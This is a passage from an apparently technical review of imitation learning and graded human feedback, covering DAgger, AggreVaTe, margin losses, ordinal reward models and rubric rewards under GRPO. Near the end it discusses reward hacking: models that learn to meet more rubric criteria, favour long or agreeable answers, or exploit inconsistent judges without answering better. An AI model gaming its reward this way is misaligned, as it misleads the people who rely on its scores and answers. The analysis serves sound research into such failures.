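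If the expert can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and counting disagreements is a reasonable approximation. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behavioural cloning, whose extra cost can grow with the square of T.

In a kart-racing game with a track floating in space, DAgger learned to steer from a human expert and stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. Behavioural cloning didn't improve as the expert drove more laps. The penalty in this test was the squared error in steering, so it grew with the distance between the learner's action and the expert's. In another test, the task was to recognise handwritten words letter by letter, and the letters were unrelated labels. DAgger identified 85.5% of them, compared with 83.6% for a learner trained only on cases where the previous letter was correct.

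Within each test, the competing imitation methods used the same kind of penalty, so DAgger's success shows the value of collecting labels in the right states, not which penalty is better. DAgger also beat SEARN, an older method designed to take future costs into account, at Super Mario Bros. But that test used an approximation of SEARN that differed from a method that ignores costs only in how it combined successive policies.

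### Weighting disagreements in AggreVaTe

Ross and Bagnell (2014) point out in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that counting disagreements with the expert could teach a car to drive off a cliff. Suppose a drive takes 100 steps, and the best policy that stays on the road disagrees with the expert at five of them. Another policy drives off the cliff at the first step, which counts as one disagreement. After that, the expert always advises going straight ahead, which is easy to imitate. The second policy is judged better because it disagrees with the expert in 1% of the states it visits, compared with 5% for the first.

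Their alternative, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), records the cost of actions. The learner performs the task up to a random step and tries an action there. The expert then takes over until the end, and the learner records the total cost from the trial action onwards, known as the cost-to-go. After many runs, it trains a policy to choose actions with a low cost-to-go. An action that sends the car off the cliff has a very high cost-to-go, because even the expert can't save the car once it is falling.

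With enough runs and rounds of training, AggreVaTe guarantees that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T × ε_cost

where ε_cost is the average extra cost per step of the best policy the learner can represent, again assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose that policy disagrees with the expert at 2 steps in 100, that a typical disagreement costs 0.5, and that the worst possible one costs 20. Over 100 steps, DAgger's formula allows an extra cost of 40, while AggreVaTe's allows 1.

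Ross and Bagnell offer theory but no experiments, and they acknowledge that cost estimates are slow to collect. A 100-step run gives DAgger 100 labels but AggreVaTe only the cost of one action in one state. They suggest starting with DAgger to get a reasonable policy, then refining it with AggreVaTe.

#### A successor for neural networks

AggreVaTe's direct successor is the method that Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) present in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*. It improves a neural network's policy in small steps, so it doesn't have to retrain on all the data after every round. For tasks with a short list of actions, one version of the update is

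new π(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(−η × Q_E(s, a))

where Q_E is the cost-to-go under the expert and η sets the size of the step.

Suppose the reading lamp starts with a 20% probability of choosing each level, and η is 0.5. The value gaps of 6, 4, 2, 0 and 2 can serve as losses, since adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the resulting probabilities. One update gives levels 1 to 5 probabilities of 3%, 7%, 19%, 52% and 19%. If every wrong level instead had a loss of 3.5, which is the average of their gaps, level 4 would get 59% and each of the others 10%. After many updates, both versions choose level 4 almost every time. Until then, the graded version makes its mistakes mostly at levels 3 and 5.

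Sun and colleagues report that the method learned faster and reached better solutions than reinforcement learning without an expert's costs, both on simulated robots and in a parsing task that involved working out from raw images how the parts of an expression relate. That baseline is fairly easy to beat, since the expert's costs contain so much extra information. More notably, the method could outperform an imperfect expert. When another action has a lower cost-to-go than the expert's choice, the learner can adopt it, whereas a learner that counts disagreements would be penalized for the improvement.

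### Constant and scaled margins

A margin is the amount by which training makes the demonstrated action score higher than each alternative. A constant margin is the same for every alternative, while a scaled margin is larger for worse ones.

#### A constant margin with a reward

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, use a constant margin. Their method, DQfD, trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value Q of each action in a game, first from recordings of a human player and then also from its own play. For each state in the recordings, it adds the loss

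max over all a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, h)

where h is the player's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. The loss is zero once every other action scores at least 0.8 below the player's.

The margin sets only a minimum lead for the demonstrated action, and the game's reward determines how much worse each other action is. For example, if someone demonstrates level 4 for reading and the lamp's estimates are the true values of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 10, the loss is already zero because the next-best levels are 2 points behind. The margin is still necessary because the recordings never show what most actions lead to. Without it, an untried action could keep an arbitrarily high estimate, which would distort the estimates for earlier states.

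The margin conflicts with the reward when another action is nearly as good as the player's, or better. DQfD limits this conflict by applying the margin only to the recordings and not to its own play. It scored higher than the best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games, while a network trained purely to imitate the player did worse than the player in every game. A similar learner without demonstrations did worse than DQfD in 41 of the 42 games over the first million steps, and needed 83 million steps on average to catch up.

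DQfD started with much lower scores and learned more slowly on the two games where Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss. Replacing the margin loss with cross-entropy, which also treats wrong actions as unrelated labels, gave worse results too. They didn't try a margin that varied between wrong actions.

Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) grades rewards by size. Earlier learners of this type capped every reward at 1, so in the game Private Eye a reward of 25,000 points counted the same as one of 10, much as a pass-or-fail reward can't distinguish between two correct answers. DQfD instead uses the logarithm of 1 plus the reward. This preserves the order of single rewards but compresses the differences, so that five rewards of 10 points count for slightly more than one of 25,000. DQfD averaged 40,908 points in Private Eye, compared with a previous best of 15,807, but the demonstrations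 may explain most of the improvement, since the human player was far better at this game than earlier learners.

Later work kept the margin. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combines it with a reward model learned from people's comparisons, so the rest of the grading comes from human judgements instead of the game's score. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) uses the same loss, and *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to a team of five drones.

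#### A scaled margin without a reward

A robot that learns only from demonstrated routes has no reward to fill in the differences. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, build them into the margin. Their learner divides a map into cells and gives each cell a cost based on features such as slope or vegetation. A planning program then finds the cheapest route. Training adjusts how much each feature counts until, as far as possible,

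R(demonstrated route) ≥ R(other route) + L(other route)

for every other route, where R is minus the total cost. In its simplest form, L is the number of cells on the other route that the teacher did not visit. A route with 2 such cells must lose by at least 2 points, and a route with 20 must lose by at least 20.

For the lamp, a scaled margin might require level 4 to outscore each other level by one point for every step between them, while a constant margin might require it to outscore every other level by one point. If the scores met these requirements exactly and level 4 became unavailable, level 3 would rank above level 1 under the scaled margin, but the two would be tied under the constant margin.

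Like action distance, this count may not match the loss of value. If a route over a cliff differs from the teacher's in a single cell, the teacher's route would need to score only 1 point better. Ratliff and colleagues therefore suggest that designers mark particular actions as poor choices, which increases the margin against them.

Their theoretical argument for scaling the margin is that the total loss over n maps grows only slightly faster than the square root of n if some set of feature weights meets all the margins. If every wrong route needed the same margin, their bound would be much weaker and would grow with the size of the map. They also found that smoothing L, so that routes close to the teacher's count as less wrong, worked somewhat better.

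They compared their planner with a classifier that chose one move at a time. The classifier predicted 70% to 85% of the teacher's moves but produced poor routes. It lacked both a planner and a scaled margin, and they didn't train the same planner with a constant margin, so the results don't show how much the scaled margin contributed. In the same year, Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) extended the approach in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* and kept the scaled margin.

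### Labels of severity

People can also grade mistakes directly by saying how serious they are. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses such labels for side effects that a robot's task reward leaves out. A person labels an action's side effect as none, mild or severe. For example, breaking a vase is mild on a carpet and severe on a hard floor. The robot learns to predict these labels in new states, converts them to penalties of 0, 5 and 10, and adds them to the cost of its task. If a person only expresses disapproval, the robot assumes the side effect is severe.

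In one simulated task, a robot crosses a city, and each move carries a penalty of 1. Driving over dry grass is a mild side effect, and driving over grass with puddles is a severe one. Suppose the robot has three routes, two of which cross grass for one move.

| Route | Moves | Side effect | Total with severity labels | Total with plain disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grass | 14 | mild | 19 | 24 |
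| Grass with puddles | 10 | severe | 20 | 20 |
| Pavement only | 17 | none | 17 | 17 |

The robot takes the pavement with either kind of feedback. If roadworks close the pavement, a robot trained with severity labels crosses the dry grass, while one trained on disapproval without severity labels takes the shorter route through the puddles. Severity therefore matters most when every available route has side effects.

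The evidence that severity labels improve behaviour is weak. When the robot learned from a single kind of feedback, approval with severity labels did about as well as plain approval, and both needed more feedback than corrections did. When the robot combined the two kinds of approval, learning the severities took significantly more samples.

Anand and Saisubramanian's full method, which chooses where to ask for feedback and what kind to request, generally avoided side effects as well as or better than the other methods tested. One of those methods caused more side effects, especially where some were unavoidable. Anand and Saisubramanian attribute this to its failure to distinguish mild from severe penalties. Avoiding side effects also took more time. In the city task, the full method's routes had an average cost of 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects.

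A program generated all the severity labels, and the method assumes that feedback is accurate. People might disagree about what counts as severe, or change their minds as the crowdworkers who rated the robot arm did. The labels also only rank side effects by severity, so the designer must choose the size of each penalty. With a penalty of 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one, the robot would cause one severe side effect to avoid three mild ones, which is the wrong choice if the severe one is really 20 times as harmful as a mild one.

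### When cost estimates mislead

A learner that relies on its cost estimates can do worse than one that only counts errors. If the costs at the two bends were swapped, the cost-weighting robot would turn left every time and incur a cost of 100 per walk, compared with an expected 50.5 for the coin-tossing robot. But the estimates don't have to be precise. As long as the robot passes each bend equally often, they only need to rank the second error as worse than the first. Ross and Bagnell similarly argue that even a crude estimate, such as that driving off a cliff has a very high cost, may improve a policy.

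Rare disasters are harder to estimate. Suppose a risky action brings a penalty of 1,000 one time in a hundred and none otherwise, while a safe one always brings a penalty of 5. The risky action's average penalty is 10, so the safe one is better. But 100 trials of the risky action have a 37% chance of including no accident, and in that case the learner would estimate its penalty as zero and choose it. An expert who knew the risk could have prevented this with a single label naming the safe action. Inferring the penalty from the expert's mistakes would be no easier, because under a Boltzmann model people hardly ever choose disastrous options.

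An accurate estimate can still be wrong for the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe a driver with a choice between a short, narrow road beside cliffs and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert can drive the short road at a cost of 10 and the long one at a cost of 20, but no policy the learner can represent can stay on the short road. AggreVaTe compares 10 with 20, takes the short road and eventually falls. (The expert's plain label would recommend the short road too.)

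Their other algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), lets the learner's own policy continue after the trial action, so the cost of the short road would reflect a fall. However, NRPI needs starting states similar to those a good policy would visit. If these all come from an expert who never takes the long road, the learner gets no systematic practice on it.

People also find it hard to state costs directly. Ratliff and colleagues had a trainer mark regions of a map as low, medium or high cost. The trainer knew how the planner worked, adjusted the labels after watching the results, and had already seen the cost maps that the scaled-margin method learned. The trainer's maps looked right, but the routes planned from them were significantly worse than those from the learned maps. This is probably because a planner needs the right ratios between costs as well as the right order. If crossing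 a cell of grass should cost 20 times as much as a cell of road but costs only 5 times as much on the map, the robot will cut across one cell of grass to save six cells of road.

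## Graded judgements in training language models

The trainer who labelled Ratliff and colleagues' maps could not state good costs, but a learner could infer them from routes. Similarly, when companies train language models, a person called a rater says which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and a reward model computes a score for each answer. The prompt is the state and a whole answer is one action, so non-optimal actions range from an answer with one clumsy sentence to one that recommends a dangerous drug.

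### The Bradley-Terry loss

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model with two options, the probability that a rater prefers answer w to answer l is

P(w preferred to l) = σ(d), where d = r(x, w) − r(x, l) and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, this means minimising

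loss = −log σ(d)

averaged over all pairs, where w is now the answer the rater preferred. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer is 1 point ahead and 0.05 when it is 3 points ahead. Since the loss never stops falling, a single comparison pulls the two scores apart without limit. Only conflicting comparisons hold them together.

The label "A is better" does not record how much better. A rater who rejects a clumsy sentence and one who rejects a dangerous drug give the same label. As with other Boltzmann choices, many labels can show how much better A is, provided that the raters who disagree with the majority are making mistakes. If 80 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the total loss is smallest when the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(80 / 20), or 1.39 points. But this takes many raters, or many similar pairs from which the reward model can generalise.

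### Three ways to add strength by hand

A rater can also state the degree directly, for example by calling one answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe three earlier ways of putting these labels into the loss:

- Meta's Llama 2 (2023) subtracted a margin m from the difference, giving −log σ(d − m). One version used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four labels.
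- NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 project (2024) multiplied the loss by a weight of 3, 2 or 1, giving −m × log σ(d).
- Apple's researchers (2024) replaced the label with a probability p, such as 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%. The loss is then −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d).

The three methods treat strength differently. The margin resembles the scaled margin in *Maximum Margin Planning*, in which a worse route has to lose by more. The weight makes one strong preference count as much as three slight ones, which is similar to Loftin and colleagues' suggestion of interpreting "Great!" as a more certain "good". The probability can be read as the chance that another rater would agree. Only the probability gives a single pair a finite target for the difference in scores, from 0.6 points for the weakest label to 2.9 for the strongest.

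Suppose 80 raters call A significantly better than B, and 20 call B slightly better than A. The following differences minimise the total loss.

| Loss | Points by which A leads B |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, ignoring strength | 1.39 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 4.11 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 2.48 |
| Probabilities of 95% and 75% | 1.45 |

The same judgements lead to anything from 1.4 to 4.1 points. Doubling both margins would raise the 4.1 to 7.1, and the method gives no way to tell which is right. Afsharrad and colleagues object that designers have to choose these numbers by hand, and that the losses don't come from any model of how people pick a label. The second objection is slightly overstated for the probabilities, which do have a natural meaning.

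The same additions work in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the policy itself to define a reward:

r̂(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the policy in training and π_ref is a fixed reference, usually the same model before this stage. An answer has a high reward if training has made it more likely. (This β controls how far the policy moves from the reference and isn't the rationality coefficient.) Putting r̂ in place of r in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss. A variant from 2024 subtracts an offset from the difference, as Llama 2 did with its margin:

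loss = −log σ(r̂(x, w) − r̂(x, l) − offset)

With β = 0.1 and an offset of 1, the policy must make the odds of the better answer against the worse one about 22,000 times what they are under the reference model before the loss falls to 0.69.

### Learning where one label ends and the next begins

Afsharrad and colleagues' own method learns the boundaries between labels from the data. It assumes that a rater perceives the difference d with some noise and picks a label according to where it falls on a line. With seven labels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better", the line needs six thresholds. The probability of a label is

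P(label) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The two labels at the ends have no outer threshold, so their intervals extend to infinity. The loss is the negative log probability of the label the rater chose.

Suppose the thresholds are at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the first answer is 2 points better. The model gives "significantly better" a probability of 38%, "better" 24%, "slightly better" 20% and "about equal" 11%. The three labels that favour the second answer have a combined probability of 8%.

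The main difference from the Bradley-Terry loss is that a mild label limits how far apart the scores should be. The next table shows the loss for a pair labelled "slightly better".

| Difference in scores | Bradley-Terry loss | Ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| 5 points | 0.01 | 4.00 |

Bradley-Terry gives the larger difference a lower loss. The ordinal loss is smallest at a difference of 1 point, the middle of the interval, so training with it reduces a difference of 5 towards 1.

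If the model already puts every difference in the right interval, doubling all the rewards and thresholds lowers the loss further, so both can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Because the rewards have to fit between the thresholds, the penalty keeps the rewards small too. In one set of runs with the penalty, the average scores of preferred and rejected answers settled between about 2 and −2 on new data. Without the penalty, they kept growing.

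A second version, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of d, so the cost grows with the number of levels by which the model misses. (As printed, the formula gives "slightly better" exactly the same loss as "about equal", which cannot be intended.)

### Fewer errors, and perhaps smaller ones

Afsharrad and colleagues compared a standard Bradley-Terry model with their ordinal model on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a good and a bad answer. Both models started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama and learned from the same comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model scored the bad answer higher 433 times, and the ordinal model did so 282 times, 35% fewer. The scale of the scores cannot affect this count, because it depends only on which answer scores higher.

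They also report that the ordinal model's errors were much less severe. When the Bradley-Terry model erred, it scored the bad answer an average of 3.827 points above the better one, compared with 0.501 for the ordinal model. They take this 87% reduction to mean that the ordinal model errs only on ambiguous cases.

That conclusion holds only if a point means the same thing in both models, and it probably doesn't. Multiplying the ordinal model's scores by 7.6 would leave every ranking unchanged but raise its average error to the Bradley-Terry model's level. The threshold penalty holds the ordinal model's scores down, while Afsharrad and colleagues describe no such limit for the Bradley-Terry model. The largest errors, about 20 points for the Bradley-Terry model and 2.5 for the ordinal model, differ by a similar factor, as they would if only the units had changed. A fair comparison would first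 divide each error by the model's typical score difference between good and bad answers. The 35% reduction in the number of errors still holds, but the 87% reduction in their size should not count as evidence of better judgement.

The comparison with the older ways of using strength is closer. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on two data sets and tested each on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a similar benchmark. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and data set, calculated from their results.

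| Use of strength | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weight | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Probability | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal, symmetrical thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal, unrestricted thresholds | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The ordinal version with symmetrical thresholds treats "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" as equally large differences in opposite directions. It came first in 7 of the 12 tests, but it led the best older method by less than 2 points on average. The other two ordinal versions did no better than margins or weights. All runs used the same random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

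It is also unclear how much the exact strengths contribute. In one test, the researchers moved every training label up or down one level at random. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6% with the changed labels and 84.3% with the originals. They conclude that the method is robust to raters who use the scale differently. But the changes never reversed which answer was labelled better, and they mostly average out over thousands of pairs. A better test of whether the model needs the strengths would be to shuffle them while keeping the preferred answer in each pair the same.

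The ordinal model learned something about preference strength. On 448 new pairs, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. The best reward model trained with an older loss, with thresholds fitted afterwards, scored 16% and 49%.

### From graded ratings to votes

Many projects collect strengths and then discard them. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, examined major open projects from 2020 to 2024. All of them asked raters for degrees of preference, but their reward-model losses reduced each rating to a vote for one answer or the other. Some projects dropped ties and others counted them as half a vote for each side. (Llama 2 is on the list, although its margin kept some of the strength.)

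Suppose five raters compare two answers on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive scores favour the first answer. For one prompt the scores are 3, 3, 3, −1 and −1, which average 1.4. For another they are 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, which average −0.6. If each score is counted only as a vote, the first answer wins three to two on both prompts, so training a Bradley-Terry model on the votes pushes the difference in reward between the answers towards 0.41 in both cases.

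Besides keeping the finer scores, a learner has to combine them well. Kagrecha and colleagues asked how many raters it takes to predict the spread of opinion in a wider group, and compared two methods. The simpler one takes the share of raters at or below each score and moves it towards a typical distribution. The other is a small neural network that takes as input which rater gave which score and learns from past questions how the wider group tends to respond.

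Their data came from 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. One question asked how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers used 20 of the workers as raters and the other 19 as the wider group, and merged scores to create 5-point and 2-point versions of the scale.

| Scale | Reduction in raters needed with the neural network |
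|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6% (17 instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

For each point on the scale, the simpler method uses only whether a rater's score lies above or below it. This loses no information on a 2-point scale, but on a longer one it discards how far the score is from each point. If a usually harsh rater gives something a mild −1, other people probably like it, and the network can learn this. STEADY, described earlier, corrects for personal scales in a similar way.

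With losses closer to those used for reward models, the savings fell to 29% for 5 points and 36% for 11. The network also needs extra scores to learn from. Kagrecha and colleagues work through a case in which the simpler method takes 200,000 scores, from 20 raters on each of 10,000 questions. The network would need 14 raters per question, plus another 20 raters for each of 1,000 training questions, for a total of 160,000 scores and a saving of 20%.

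It isn't clear that this applies to language models. The crowdworkers gave opinions about society rather than comparing answers, and each of them responded to every question. When different raters see different prompts, many scores are missing, and the network would have to handle that. Kagrecha and colleagues also didn't train a reward model on the combined scores. They assume that better summaries of the ratings would lead to better reward models, which is plausible but untested.

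### Six answers with the same reward

After training a reward model, designers use it to score new answers one at a time. For some tasks they replace it with a test, such as a check that a mathematical result is correct, or with a rubric, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. They can then reward only answers that pass completely, which treats all other answers as equally bad, or give partial credit, which treats some as worse than others.

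The choice matters especially in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, and each gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then calculates

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. As in COACH, the advantage is measured relative to the learner's current behaviour, here estimated from the other answers in the group.

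The next table shows a group of six answers, none of which satisfies the whole rubric.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric points | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Advantage with partial credit | 1.55 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −1.55 |
| Advantage with pass or fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With pass-or-fail rewards, if all six answers fail, every reward equals the group average of 0, so the rewards provide no training signal. The same happens once the model is good enough that all six pass. If exactly one answer passes, it gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others get −0.45 each, whether they earned 90% of the points or 10%.

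In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this would happen. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. A larger language model, the judge, decided whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric. The researchers then took the 6,000 answers from a training run, in 1,000 groups of six, and calculated the score each answer would have received under eight different rewards.

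Pass-or-fail grading gave a reward above zero to only 21 answers, so the model would have learned nothing from at least 979 of the 1,000 groups. The failed answers included some with 92%, 89% and 88% of the available credit. Four of the graded rewards, including the two that the researchers recommend, were above zero for 62.2% of the answers.

The figure of 21 depends on how strict the test was, since an answer passed only if it was perfect. If each answer independently has a 0.35% chance of passing, about 2% of groups of six contain both passes and failures. At a 10% chance this rises to 47%, and at 50% to 97%. A lower pass mark would have restored much of the signal without partial credit, though it still wouldn't distinguish between answers on the same side of the mark. Ahmadi and colleagues list no model trained on pass or fail, so the comparison covers only the rewards, not the models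 they would produce.

#### What the graded rewards achieved

The two recommended rewards raised accuracy on 500 new questions from 36.2% to 50.2% and 49.8%. One of them, the hybrid reward, is

reward = max(0, 15 × s − 4.5 × n) + 5 if the answer is perfect

where s is the share of positive points earned and n the share of negative points incurred. The other, the complexity-aware reward, is

reward = 20 × max(0, s − 0.5 × n)^1.2 × (1 + 0.2 × log(1 + c) / log 26)

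where c is the number of criteria in the rubric. Ahmadi and colleagues added the last factor so that good answers to demanding questions would produce larger updates. In GRPO it cannot do so. All six answers to a question share the same rubric, so the factor multiplies every reward in the group equally, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Whatever made this reward work, it was not the bonus for complexity.

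Partial credit alone doesn't explain the gains either. The researchers also trained a model on a plain weighted sum of the criteria, which also gives partial credit, and its accuracy reached only 39.6%. With a single overall score from the judge, accuracy was 41.2%. They blame the weighted sum's fixed weights and the single score's coarseness. They may be right, but their experiments don't isolate either cause.

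### The case for yes or no

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue for binary judgements because people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a 5-point scale, especially for narrow qualities. It is easier to say whether an answer is concise at all than whether it is concise or very concise. They also think that each judgement should come with a reason, because a rater may prefer one answer for its accuracy and another for its humour.

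The researchers started from about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers and written comments from up to three people. A language model turned the comments into judgements on named principles, such as "clarity: yes" or "includes inline comments: no". The researchers discarded the 13.8% of judgements that were "partially", because it is unclear from words like "slightly" whether an answer meets 25% or 75% of a principle. They then kept only principles on which the commenters agreed, which reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000.

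A reward model trained on these judgements takes an answer and a principle and predicts "Yes" or "No". The table compares it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers, and with a model trained on yes-or-no judgements of helpfulness alone.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes or no, helpfulness only | 79.9% | 71.4% |
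| Yes or no, many principles | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The middle row suggests that most of the improvement comes from naming the principle. Switching from comparisons to yes-or-no judgements of overall helpfulness added 1.4 and 2.5 points, and naming the principles added another 3.7 and 4.9. In the tests, the researchers also told the model which principle suited each category of question. None of the models compared learned graded scores for named principles, so we can't conclude from this result that binary labels are better than graded ones once the principle is clear.

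Nor is the reward itself binary. It is

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

An answer that the model considers 99% likely to satisfy the principle gets 4.6, and one at 60% gets 0.4. Two answers therefore rarely get identical rewards, so GRPO can learn from the difference. But the reward measures how sure the model is of a "Yes", so, as with SABL's probabilities, an answer that is certainly clear enough, but only just, could score higher than one that is probably brilliant. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter language model using a version of the reward model that reasons before it judges. The language model's score on Arena Hard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model.

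Ahmadi and colleagues' rubrics also consist of yes-or-no decisions, which they add up to a graded reward. In both papers, the judge makes small binary decisions and the learner receives a graded number, so the two approaches differ less than the titles suggest.

### Collecting points

Partial credit can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy writes a perfect answer 10% of the time and otherwise earns 30% of the points, while another always earns 90%. The first has the higher average score under pass-or-fail grading (0.10 to 0), but the second does under partial credit (0.90 to 0.37). Partial credit is right if the missing tenth is a detail, but if it is the advice to call an ambulance, the second policy fails every patient who needs one.

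In the heart study, a clinician reviewed 56 answers from the model trained with the complexity-aware reward and found 61% acceptable. Eight answers could have led to serious or life-threatening harm if someone had acted on them without further medical input, and five failed to refer the patient to emergency care when they should have.

A model can also learn to score more points without giving better answers, a form of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues note that reward models are known to give higher scores to long answers and to answers that agree with the user's beliefs. In the heart study, the two models with the largest gains took almost 10 seconds per answer, compared with about 5 for the original model and 6 for those trained on the plain sum and the single score. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the longer times to more extensive reasoning. The times would also fit models that had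 learned to mention more things so as to meet more criteria. The same judge scored the answers in training and in the final test, so the test could not have exposed a habit that raised the judge's scores without improving the answers. A clinician's review could have exposed such a habit, but the clinician didn't review the original model's answers for comparison.

Points for intermediate steps carry a similar risk. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, warn that models can exploit inconsistent judges instead of reasoning better. For instance, a judge may give faulty reasoning a high score because the final answer is right. Their method gives the judge a specific checklist for each type of step, with scores from 0 to 3. For a step that draws a conclusion from numerical limits, a 3 requires a rigorous conclusion, a 2 allows a minor slip and a 1 means a major gap in the logic. They also test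 the judge with differently worded prompts and with repeated examples. With this method, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 43.3% to 63.3% on a 2025 mathematics competition that counts only final answers, so the points for steps evidently didn't stop it from learning to solve problems.

Jiang and Ferraro give the steps a weight of 0.3 and the final answer 0.7. If both parts run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer cannot score higher than a right one. But they train with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so the weight of 0.3 cancels when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose the judge gives five wrong answers 0.5 for their steps and a sixth wrong answer 0.6. The sixth gets an advantage of 2.24 and the others get −0.45, the same as if the sixth were the only correct answer under pass-or-fail grading. A small error by the judge therefore has the most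 influence on problems that the model cannot yet solve.
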